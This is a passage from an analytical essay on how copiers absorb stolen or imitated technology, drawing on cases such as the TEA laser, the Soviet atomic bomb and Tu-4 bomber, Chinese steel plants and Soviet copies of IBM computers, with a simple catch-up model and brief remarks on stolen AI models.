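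These comparisons make it unlikely that Japan was simply following a worldwide trend. They are less useful for separating the effect of books from that of schools. Children who started school in the 1870s were reaching working age as the technical books appeared, and the industries with the most to learn from British patents probably also had the most use for workers who could read and calculate. So the evidence is stronger for Japan's whole programme of learning than for translation alone.

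The results are also better evidence about p than about m. Japan became much better at absorbing British technology that was already several decades old. By 1910 its mills produced nearly as much per unit of capital as British ones, while Chinese mills were well behind. This is a lasting gain, but it doesn't show that Japanese firms could yet advance the frontier.

### Measuring capacity before the outcome

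*Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity in its first two decades, with many different interpretations. A concept this flexible can easily become circular. If the only sign that a copier had absorptive capacity is that it succeeded, absorptive capacity can't explain its success.

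To avoid this, researchers have to measure capacity before they know the outcome. Benhabib and Spiegel used schooling in 1960 to help explain growth over the next 35 years. R&D spending is closer to what Cohen and Levinthal had in mind, because it reflects what firms are doing to learn in a particular field. The number of technical books that people can read is another possible measure, if enough people have the education to understand them.

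The number of trained engineers may be the most useful measure for a single industry. Juhász and colleagues describe research by the economist Serguey Braguinsky on Japanese cotton mills in the 1890s. Mills with at least one college-educated engineer used different mixtures of cotton, had more spindles and were more productive than mills without one. But successful mills could more easily afford engineers, so this comparison doesn't prove that the engineers caused the differences.

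All these measures have to match the technology. Average schooling might help predict whether a country can run cotton mills, but it is a poor guide to whether the country can build a jet engine. The number of people who had already designed and tested engines would be a better measure.

Predictions based on this measure of capacity will sometimes be wrong. In China, for example, the number of technical books rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet sustained rapid growth began only after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution for the delay, and conclude that technical knowledge is necessary for development but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but it means that China can't count as evidence for their theory, since they would have needed no such explanation if growth had come sooner.

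East German electronics is a similar case. The gap with West Germany widened even though East Germany had stolen designs, many trained engineers and heavy investment in microelectronics. A forecaster who looked only at the engineers and investment might have expected the country to make good use of the designs. It would be circular to conclude from this that its absorptive capacity must have been low. Explaining the failure would require identifying something else that its engineers lacked, or showing that the frontier was moving too fast for them.

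## How much of a technology is missing from the copy?

East Germany's chip engineers may have lacked tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. If a design works only for people who know things that are not in the drawings, a thief who takes the drawings gets less than the owner has.

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. He observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach someone else to ride. According to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), Polanyi's interest was partly political. He opposed government planning of science and thought officials could never manage research properly if so much of the knowledge behind it was personal. Historians and sociologists later used the idea to study how technical skills spread.

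### Learning to build a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories had not got past about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the current tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent the current across the beam rather than along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

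*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill of building the TEA laser reached Britain. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited five laboratories in North America. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a copy worked.

No one he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. A single visit was often not enough. Two attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser also failed. One British group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get the copy to work and gave up.

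Some of what visitors learned was simple once they had seen it. Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone working only from a circuit diagram would naturally put the laser's big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram correctly showed which parts to connect but didn't show how far apart to put them.

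Written information could also mislead. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such precise machining too difficult. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that a conversation between the two British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

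The laboratories with working lasers could not simply have written better instructions, because they did not fully understand the device themselves. One scientist had four mutually contradictory theories of how the more advanced version worked.

Secrecy also kept information out of print. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little. A spy could get around this secrecy by stealing a laboratory's internal records, but the records would not contain details that no one had noticed or written down.

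Collins's study was small, and he chose a new experimental technique in which tacit knowledge was unusually easy to see. He also did not rule out that someone might build the laser from published sources, or even reinvent it. So the study is good evidence that documents can leave out essential know-how, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in other fields.

### What nuclear weapons designers know

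Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the idea, because governments have put far more effort into recording and stealing the designs. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories for an essay in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They argued that designing a bomb takes so much tacit knowledge that if everyone stopped for two generations, later designers would more or less have to reinvent the bomb.

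The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb badly underestimated how much work it would take to turn theory into a usable weapon. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their work was engineering, such as learning to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

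By the 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and the results of many tests. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs still left out important physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released in the test was within 25 percent of it. Designers therefore relied on judgement to decide when to trust the programs. A physicist with a relevant background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but could not.

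This testimony could be self-serving, because many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and it suited them to say that their work required judgement that only testing can teach. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists. A more serious limitation is that most of the designers had worked only on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and a cruder bomb might need much less judgement.

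The early failures of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, seem to support the designers, but Livermore was deliberately trying something new instead of copying Los Alamos. It opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents but few people who had designed a weapon. Its first two tests failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if people can learn the skills only through personal contact.

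### The Soviet copy of the American bomb

The Soviet Union had documents describing the American plutonium bomb, but no one from the American project joined the Soviet one. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. The United States tested that bomb the next month and dropped another like it on Nagasaki in August, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, was already working on a different bomb, but his team decided it was safer to copy one that worked.

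The Soviet Union tested its copy in 1949, four years after receiving the documents. The Americans had taken slightly less time to develop the original.

The documents saved the Soviet team little laboratory work. Khariton recalled that they "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". This was probably unavoidable, because a team that cannot reproduce a result cannot tell whether it is right, or what to change when something goes wrong. Khariton first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. His scientists knew little about production, so the project brought in senior engineers to run the mechanical and electrical work. Soviet chemists had to develop their own way of making large, uniform castings of explosive. The country also had to create an entire industry to produce plutonium.

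Knowing what had worked still saved a lot of effort. The Americans had pursued several approaches at once because they could not tell which would succeed, while the Soviet team could concentrate on plutonium and on one design. Espionage was only part of the reason. The explosions of 1945 had shown everyone that a bomb was possible, and that year the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project that named both bomb materials the Americans had produced.

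The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* includes the view that espionage made the Soviet bomb "much faster and much cheaper", while MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise that copying the bomb took as long as inventing it. Both could be right. The American project is a poor benchmark for the time espionage saved, because the Soviet project had to work in a country devastated by war. The saving depends on how long the Soviet Union would have taken without Fuchs, which no one can observe. But if most of the four years went into producing plutonium, even perfect instructions for the bomb itself might have brought the test forward very little.

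Britain's programme is another reason not to use a project's length as a measure of missing know-how. More than twenty members of the British team had worked at Los Alamos, and some helped write a manual from memory. Britain nevertheless took five years to test a bomb, longer than the Soviet Union. It had fewer resources, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The British scientists also knew only the parts of the work they had done themselves. None of them, for example, could make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium.

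Pakistan seems to have had a similar experience with a bomb design from China. American officials said that China gave Pakistan detailed plans of a bomb China had already tested, but that Pakistan needed several years to master the design.

Rebuilding the skills behind its first atomic bomb may have helped the Soviet Union develop a thermonuclear weapon, which uses fusion as well as fission. It tested one in 1953, four years after its first atomic bomb. The United States had taken seven years. Britain and China were also quicker than the United States, although France was slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters most for a country's first weapon. Another explanation is that latecomers knew a thermonuclear weapon was possible, whereas American scientists had serious doubts about their early designs.

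### Chinese steel plants with and without teachers

These histories have no comparison group. A researcher could measure what know-how adds by giving many copiers the same technology and teaching only some of them how to use it. Something close to this happened in China in the 1950s, and Giorcelli and Li (2026) traced 40 years of results in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*.

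The Soviet Union agreed to help China build industrial complexes that duplicated Soviet ones. Twenty of these complexes made steel, and together they contained 304 plants. Each plant was due to receive the best Soviet machinery and blueprints. Soviet experts would then spend about three years there, training its engineers, supervisors and technicians. But deliveries ran late, and in 1960, as the alliance collapsed, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. By then 98 plants had received both machinery and training, and 91 had received only machinery. The other 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

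What each Chinese plant received from the Soviet Union largely depended on accidents. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all waiting for copies of the same Soviet blast furnace plant. A fire destroyed Taiyuan's furnace after the other two had left for China. The Soviet experts arrived late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and had time to train workers only at Baotou. A visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet products "without thinking", and much of their output became scrap.

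Giorcelli and Li found no sign that planners had favoured the more promising plants. Before the machinery arrived, all three groups had similar output, productivity and staff, and their output was following similar trends.

Plants that received new machinery but no training showed no measurable gain in the first two years. After seven years they were producing 12 percent more steel than the plants that had received nothing. The advantage then faded, and after 20 years it was no longer detectable.

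Plants that received both training and machinery kept pulling ahead of those that received machinery alone. They produced 8 percent more steel after two years, 19 percent more after 20 years and 49 percent more after 40, which is equivalent to growing about one percentage point a year faster for four decades. Trained plants did not use noticeably more workers, coke or iron, so most of the difference was in productivity.

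The machinery therefore gave plants a one-time gain, while the training seems to have made them better at improving. During the 1960s steelmakers abroad were switching to a new process that blew oxygen through molten iron, and by the end of the decade continuous casting had made the Soviet equipment obsolete. Although China was then almost closed to foreign technology, the trained plants were much more likely to adopt both methods. Plants that got only machinery were no more likely to adopt them than plants that got nothing. The trained plants were still catching up with foreign steelmakers, but they no longer needed someone to deliver each new generation of equipment.

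After China opened to Western trade in 1978, they also imported 17 percent less Western replacement equipment and exported 34 percent more steel to the West than plants that had received only machinery.

The figures come from internal industry reports, and managers in a planned economy have reasons to exaggerate. But exaggeration would explain the results only if managers at the trained plants had exaggerated more than managers at the others, by a margin that grew for 40 years.

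It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from tacit knowledge. The Soviet experts taught classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and encouraged plants to set up research laboratories. They also taught a sampling method that cut the time to check the composition of molten iron from 50 minutes to two. China could have learned some of this from books. No plant received training without machinery, so the study cannot show what training would have achieved alone. It does show that experienced people could supply something valuable that was missing from the machinery and blueprints, and a thief often gets only the blueprints.

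### Does complexity make copying harder?

A modern fighter aircraft is far more complex than a blast furnace. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that growing complexity has made the most advanced weapons much harder to imitate, even though globalisation and better communications should have made it easier. They dispute a version of Gerschenkron's argument, that latecomers can close a military gap cheaply by using the leader's research. Their evidence comes from the Anglo-German naval rivalry of 1890 to 1915 and China's efforts to imitate American stealth fighters.

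Complexity could matter so much because small chances of error add up across parts. Suppose documents let a copier get each part right 99 percent of the time, and the product fails if any part is wrong. A product with 10 parts would work at the first attempt about 90 percent of the time, but one with 500 parts would work less than 1 percent of the time. Real copiers do better than this because they can test parts separately and correct their mistakes. But each extra part is another place where the documents might leave something out, and makes it harder to find the cause when the whole product fails.

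Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh debated the article with Gilli and Gilli in *Correspondence* (2019). Robert Farley, another participant in the debate, objected that although China was behind the United States in stealth technology, it was ahead of everyone else.

Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that the slow spread of stealth was more remarkable than China's second place. In 1962, a Soviet physicist had published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections. China had examined an American stealth aircraft lost in Serbia in the 1990s, and had since run a large espionage campaign. Yet 30 years after the first American stealth aircraft entered service, they wrote, no other country had matched the best American ones. They added that second place may be worth little in combat, because a couple of loose fasteners can be enough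 to make an aircraft detectable.

This last point does not fully answer Farley, because a country could learn a great deal by copying and still build aircraft that would lose to the leader's. The slow spread of stealth is better evidence that imitation is hard. But complexity may not be the only reason it spread slowly, since few countries could afford to try and the United States kept improving its own aircraft.

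### How the missing knowledge shrinks

Some knowledge stops being tacit as a technology matures. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the method into machines, and Dennis notes that users now need training only on the machine. Similarly, people in the 1930s often failed to build a cyclotron, an early type of particle accelerator, without help from someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley. Companies can now buy accelerators for industrial use.

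Standard tools help less when the buyer has to combine them to make something new. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its nuclear weapons programme, and its researchers searched the published literature thoroughly. By 1991, after some fifteen years, it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid had disabled its reactor in 1981, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also blame a shortage of skilled people.

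Developers can also write more down. A few years after the announcement of the TEA laser, one article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow the article still telephoned the authors first, and changed the material of its electrodes as a result. Good instructions may take years to appear because developers first have to find out which details matter. That may be one reason technical books were so useful to Japan in the late nineteenth century, when it was learning methods British firms had used for decades.

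Hiring someone with experience can be quicker, as when Moses Brown hired Samuel Slater to get his spinning machines working. But one person's experience covers only part of a complex technology. Britain had more than twenty people from Los Alamos and still had gaps in its knowledge of how to build the bomb. Slater's experience covered more of what Brown needed because he had learned to run a whole mill.

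Copiers who can't hire the right people have to learn by trial and error. This is easiest when trials are cheap and the result is obvious, as with the TEA laser. Los Alamos used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months of experiments, which few organisations could afford. The cost of experiments would also matter to an AI developer trying to rediscover a rival's unwritten methods. Trial and error does give the copier's own people the skills, although they can lose those skills if they stop practising.

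Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge usually slows a weapons programme rather than stopping it. How much the delay matters depends on how long the copied technology stays useful. The Chinese steel plants without Soviet training needed about seven years to get the most out of their new machinery, and continuous casting made it obsolete within a few more years.

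## How does the speed of the frontier change what a copy is worth?

If steelmakers abroad had stopped improving, a seven-year delay would have done little harm to the Chinese steel plants that received machinery without training. The value of a copy therefore depends partly on g, the rate at which the frontier grows.

In the catch-up equation, the copier's level relative to the frontier, a, changes at the rate

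da/dt = p − (p + g − m)a

and, if p + g is greater than m, settles at

a* = p / (p + g − m)

In Nelson and Phelps's model, which has no m, the gap settles at g/p times the copier's own technology, so the gap doubles if the frontier moves twice as fast.

### How a one-off gain fades

Suppose that a theft lifts the copier above a* but changes nothing else. Let z be the extra height, a − a*. Putting a = a* + z into the first equation cancels the constant terms and leaves

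dz/dt = −(p + g − m)z

which has the solution

z(t) = z(0) × e^(−(p + g − m)t)

The gain therefore shrinks at the rate p + g − m. It shrinks faster when g is high, because the frontier moves away from the stolen technology, and more slowly when the copier does more research of its own. A high p also makes it shrink faster, because a copier that absorbs knowledge quickly would soon have learned the stolen technology anyway.

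In the lecture notes *Determinants of Total Factor Productivity*, Whelan (2021) simulates a country that starts above its long-run position relative to the frontier. The frontier grows by 2 percent a year, m is 1 percent and p is 4 percent, so the country ends up at 80 percent of the frontier. Its technology never gets worse, but for a long time it improves more slowly than the frontier. With these numbers, half of the initial advantage remains after nearly 14 years.

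### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.10, g is 0.20 and m is 0.05 per year. The frontier then moves at a pace closer to that of computing or AI than to that of steelmaking. The copier settles at 0.10/0.25, or 0.40 of the frontier.

A theft then lifts the copier to 0.70 of the frontier's level. Its growth rate immediately drops from 20 percent a year to about 9 percent, because it has much less left to copy, while the frontier keeps growing at 20 percent. Three years later the copier is at 0.54 and has lost more than half of its gain on the frontier. The table compares this with three cases in which the theft also changes how the copier learns or does research.

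| What the theft changes | Relative level after 3 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| The copier stops its own research (m falls to 0) | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| The copier absorbs knowledge faster (p rises to 0.20) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| The copier does better research (m rises to 0.20) | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

If the copier stops its own research, it falls below its original level relative to the frontier in less than six years and stays there, further behind than if it had stolen nothing.

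Only the rise in m lets the copier keep gaining on the frontier after the theft. But in this case m has to quadruple, which is a lot to expect from one stolen technology. Even then, the copier only matches the frontier's growth rate, so it approaches the frontier without overtaking it.

In the first case, the relative gain fades sooner when the frontier grows faster. Half of it is gone after 4.6 years if the frontier grows by 10 percent a year, after 2.8 years at 20 percent, and after 1.5 years at 40 percent.

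By contrast, Nelson and Phelps found that education is worth more when technology is advancing quickly. In their model, raising p by 1 percent raises the copier's long-run level by g/(p + g) percent. If p is 0.10, that is about 0.17 percent when the frontier grows by 2 percent a year and 0.67 percent when it grows by 20 percent. So when the frontier speeds up, a copier has more reason to invest in its engineers and less to gain from any single theft.

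The equation doesn't explain every gain that fades quickly. East German industries also lost more than half of an unusual improvement within three years, yet West German industry was growing far slower than 20 percent a year. The equation fits that result only if p is very high, which is implausible for a country under an embargo. Some of the fading probably came from things the equation leaves out, such as errors in the productivity data.

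### When copying takes too long

In the example, the thief can use the stolen technology at once, but in practice a copier may need years to make it work, and the frontier keeps moving in the meantime. If the frontier grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, a perfect copy of today's best technology will be at 67 percent of the frontier in two years and 45 percent in four.

Copying the best existing technology helps only if it takes less time than the copier would need to reach the same level without copying. A copier at 0.40 of this frontier is about 4.6 years behind, so it gains nothing from a copy that takes longer than that to finish.

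### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The Soviet Union quickly finished one of its most ambitious copies, but jet aircraft soon made it obsolete. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers on missions against Japan made emergency landings near Vladivostok. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. It badly wanted them because the United States had refused to supply any heavy bombers and the Soviet air force had only about 32 usable four-engine bombers, all of an outdated type.

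Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* recounts how Joseph Stalin ordered an exact copy of the B-29 bomber in June 1945. He cancelled a bomber that the designer Andrei Tupolev was already working on and put Tupolev in charge of the copy, which became the Tu-4. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and produced 40,000 detailed drawings.

Soviet engineers spent one year designing the Tu-4, their copy of the B-29, and built the first aircraft in the second, according to CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, a 2001 report on research by the museum curator Von Hardesty. The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Getting it into service took about two more years. The engines overheated, the propellers often failed and the landing gear sometimes would not extend. *Tu-4 BULL*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists,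 dates its deployment to 1949, five years after the B-29 entered combat.

It is hard to say how much time the copy saved, because no one knows when Tupolev's own bomber would have been ready. Tupolev thought it could surpass the B-29 in range and payload. But it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

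To build the Tu-4, Tupolev had to organise 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and research institutes, many of which had to learn to make things that were new to Soviet industry. Even the aluminium skin was difficult, because the B-29's was a sixteenth of an inch thick and Soviet mills, which used metric sizes, could not produce that. The engineers worked out how strong each piece had to be and chose sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. The finished aircraft was only about 1 percent heavier than the B-29.

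Chemists also had to work out the composition of American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. The hardest part was the remote-control system that aimed and fired the guns using analogue computers. Soviet engineers copied it, although Western observers had thought this was beyond Soviet industry.

The Soviet Union did not copy every part of the bomber. The engine was a Soviet design descended from American engines that the country had made under licence. Soviet factories couldn't make large enough tyres, so agents bought them from war-surplus dealers in the West.

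### How soon jets overtook it

In November 1950, about a year after the Tu-4 entered service, Soviet-built MiG-15 jet fighters began attacking American B-29s over Korea. Smithsonian magazine's *The Day Soviet Aircraft Attacked American Pilots* describes a battle on 12 April 1951 in which about 30 MiG-15s attacked 39 B-29s escorted by nearly 50 jet fighters. The MiGs shot down three bombers and badly damaged seven. A museum curator told the magazine that the B-29 "was an antique" by 1951.

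The American air force lost 16 B-29s to enemy action in the year from November 1950, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Strategic Bombing*. It then flew them almost entirely at night. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, would have been just as vulnerable to Western jets, because the newest American fighter, the F-86, was about as good as the MiG-15s that the B-29s faced.

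Soviet factories nevertheless kept building the Tu-4 until 1952 and produced 847 of them. The air force began replacing it with a jet bomber, the Tu-16, in 1954. The Tu-4 was thus the country's main long-range bomber for roughly as long as it had spent in development and testing.

### Did the industrial learning outlast the aircraft?

Hardesty's history concludes that the Tu-4 rapidly modernised Soviet aviation, although Soviet technology remained inferior to the West's. Air & Space Forces Magazine goes further and credits the plane with bringing the entire Soviet aircraft industry "into the modern airpower age". These are historians' judgements, and neither article measures what Soviet factories could do before and after the project.

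The later work of Tupolev's bureau supports them. In 1951 it flew the Tu-85, a development of the B-29 design that was more than 50 percent heavier than the original and had nearly twice the range. This shows that the engineers could improve on what they had copied. But the Soviet Union cancelled the Tu-85 because another Tupolev bomber, the Tu-95, could fly as far and much faster using turboprop engines, in which a jet turbine drives the propeller. The bureau did not need another American bomber to copy before it could design the Tu-16 and the Tu-95.

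Some of the learning was about management. Tupolev had each ministry appoint a senior official personally responsible for delivering its parts on time. Sergei Korolev later used the same arrangement in the Soviet space programme. Dmitry Markov, who ran the Tu-4 project from day to day, went on to lead the design of a supersonic bomber.

However, the Soviet Union had led the world in building large bombers in the 1930s, and Tupolev was an experienced designer, so he might have developed good jet bombers without seeing a B-29. The MiG-15 came from a different design bureau, so Soviet aviation was also improving by other routes. Researchers have no comparison group of similar factories that did not work on the Tu-4, so they cannot isolate its effect as Giorcelli and Li did for training in Chinese steel plants.

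The project probably raised m, though no one can say by how much. Unlike the Chinese engineers who assembled ten Spey engines, Soviet workers had to make nearly every part of the Tu-4 themselves, hundreds of times over. Much of what they learned about alloys, electronics and quality control would have been useful for jets too. The project could have taught them much less if the Soviet Union had bought most of the parts abroad, as it did with the tyres.

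### Races and thresholds

The relative level a is a good measure of what a copy is worth in a race, where the result depends on how the copier compares with its rivals. Fighter aircraft and products that compete for the same customers are in this kind of race. A copy in a race can lose most of its value even if it works as well as before.

Other technologies have a threshold. Once they are good enough to do a certain job, they remain useful even if someone else has a better version. A copied vaccine still protects people after another company develops a better one, and the atomic bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 could destroy a city however advanced American bombs became.

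The speed of the frontier matters less for the absolute gain, which is the difference between the copier's actual technology, A, and what it would have been without the theft. In the equation, this difference shrinks at the rate p − m, which does not depend on g. That rate is only 5 percent a year in the worked example, so 86 percent of the absolute gain remains after three years, compared with 47 percent of the relative gain. Most of the relative loss comes from the frontier advancing.

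In a threshold case, the copier gains time. Suppose the frontier is at 100, a job requires a level of 70, and the theft lifts the copier from 40 to 70. If the copier would otherwise have kept growing at 20 percent a year, the theft lets it do the job 2.8 years earlier. If it had no access to outside knowledge and grew at only 5 percent a year through its own research, the theft would save it about 11 years. Such a theft is therefore most valuable to a copier with few other ways to learn.

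The value of many technologies, including the Tu-4, depends partly on meeting a fixed threshold and partly on keeping up with rivals. In October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a test. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that without the Tu-4, the Soviet Union could not have delivered its atomic bombs for many years. The aircraft could reach Europe and Japan, but the United States only on a one-way flight. It met the threshold for carrying a bomb to many targets, but it also had to get past defending fighters, which were improving quickly.

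Rivals can also raise a threshold on purpose. The United States responded to the Tu-4 and its jet successors by building anti-aircraft missiles and radar-guided guns, which made the bomber less likely to get through. These defenses also cost the United States money, which benefited the Soviet Union in a way that no measure of Soviet technology would include.

A stolen AI model could lose value in a similar way. If it can find security flaws in software, it will keep that ability when better models appear. But defenders with a better model may already have fixed the flaws it can find. How long it stays useful for finding flaws would depend on how quickly AI improves and how quickly defenders update their software.

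## Why do some copiers stay dependent?

After copying the B-29, Andrei Tupolev's bureau went on to design its own jet bombers. The Soviet computer industry, by contrast, copied one generation of IBM mainframes, the large computers that businesses and governments used, and then had to copy the next. It also cloned American minicomputers from the mid-1970s and the IBM personal computer in the 1980s.

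A copier can stay dependent because of compatibility lock-in, which makes a copied standard hard to switch away from, or crowding out, in which copying replaces the copier's own research. Both lower m, but either can occur without the other.

### Why the Soviet bloc chose IBM's design

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet users badly needed something similar. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), Soviet computers were so inconsistent that a program from one site could be useless at another site with the same model. Manufacturers supplied little software, so users had to write much of their own.

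The Soviet Union had about 8,500 computers, compared with more than 100,000 in the United States. Most of the Soviet machines were designed for scientific calculation, but planners wanted machines that could process economic data. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common Soviet computer for that purpose, performed about 25,000 operations a second and ran for an average of 20 hours before it failed. American data-processing computers performed several million operations a second and could run for several hundred hours.

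In 1966 an institute under Sergei Lebedev, a leading Soviet computer designer, drew up plans for a family of compatible Soviet computers. Its report cited IBM's System/360 as an encouraging example, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The project became known as Ryad ("series") or the ES EVM, from the Russian for "unified system of electronic computers". A later CIA study dates the final decision to follow IBM's design to 1969.

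The main attractions of copying IBM were that engineers could start from a design they knew would work, and users would get a huge library of programs that IBM and its customers had already written. The bloc could also fill gaps in its own production with imported IBM machines or IBM-compatible Western printers and tape drives.

To get these benefits, Soviet engineers had to copy many small details. The 360 stored text and numbers in bytes of eight binary digits, or bits. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Lebedev's best computer, the BESM-6, used six-bit units, and the Minsk-32 used seven-bit units. Changing to eight bits made it easier to exchange data with IBM machines but harder to reuse existing Soviet programs and data.

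### Why each new generation had to follow IBM

Lock-in grows the longer people use a standard. Suppose a better machine would save a computing centre 100,000 roubles a year for seven years, but can't run the centre's existing programs. Switching is then worth up to 700,000 roubles. If each year's new programs add 100,000 roubles to the cost of converting them all, the centre would gain by switching after three years on the old standard, when conversion costs 300,000 roubles, but not after eight, when it costs 800,000.

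Lock-in also discourages engineers from improving a standard that someone else controls. If Soviet engineers had added a useful instruction to their version of the 360, IBM's programs would not have used it, and Soviet programs that used it would not have run on imported IBM machines.

IBM could change the standard because its customers and programmers would follow. It introduced the System/370 in 1970, before any ES computer was in regular production. The 370 could run programs written for the 360, but IBM's newer operating systems relied on features the 360 lacked, such as virtual memory, which lets programs use more memory than the machine physically has. If the Soviet bloc had stayed with the 360, it would have kept the old programs but gradually lost access to new ones. It had copied IBM largely for the software, so it had little choice but to copy the 370 too, and it began producing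 its own versions in the late 1970s.

### What happened to the domestic designs

The Soviet Union lacked the technology to build the whole ES family of computers alone, so it pressed its allies to help. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed in late 1968. They were reluctant because they already had computer programmes that suited their own needs. All of them except East Germany also held licences to make Western-style computers that were incompatible with the ES machines.

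The Soviet Union had at least one strong computer design of its own, the BESM-6. By the CIA's figures, it added two numbers in 1.1 microseconds, while the IBM 360-65, one of IBM's larger models, took 1.3. The BESM-6 used individual transistors instead of integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. It had much less memory than the IBM machine, and addition speed is only one measure of a computer's performance. Still, the comparison suggests that Soviet designers could do good original work with poor components.

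Soviet factories kept making the BESM-6 for 19 years, though they built only 355. Lebedev's institute later designed a successor called Elbrus. Original Soviet computer design survived, but mostly for specialised users. The country gave up the chance to make a domestic design the standard for everyone else.

### Was the decision to copy IBM a mistake?

The online history *RYAD* calls the decision to copy IBM's design "a tremendous blow" to Soviet designers, who then had to keep up with its rapid changes using components years behind IBM's. Some prominent Soviet scientists had wanted to base the new family on the BESM or Minsk. The designer Bashir Rameev preferred to work with the British company ICL, which could have supplied experienced engineers as well as designs. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* describes political and bureaucratic intrigue around the project, so the decision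 may not have been made on technical merit alone.

In 1973 the CIA thought that copying IBM was a sound idea but that the Soviet bloc was carrying it out badly. The project was at least three years late. When it began, Soviet factories were not mass-producing integrated circuits. They made an estimated 30 to 40 million in 1972, but building 3,000 of the simpler ES computers a year would have required 50 to 60 million, and weapons makers wanted the same chips. The computers also needed magnetic disc units, which the Soviet Union barely produced. Adapting IBM's programs proved harder than expected, which delayed the software too.

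These problems made the computers expensive. An ES-1030 cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, five times the price of the roughly equivalent IBM 360-40. The smaller ES-1020 was about as powerful as the old Minsk-32 but was likely to cost nearly twice as much. Soviet officials apparently hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 ES computers a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred. A factory in Minsk that was supposed to switch to the new computers kept making the Minsk-32.

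A Soviet design would have run into most of the same trouble, since the chip shortage would have held up an original computer too. This makes the CIA's explanation for the early delays more convincing than one that blames the choice of IBM. But in 1973 it was too early to see the long-term effects of lock-in. The CIA predicted that the ES computers would keep the Soviet industry behind the West, because Soviet factories tended to freeze a design once production began, and IBM was already moving on to newer designs.

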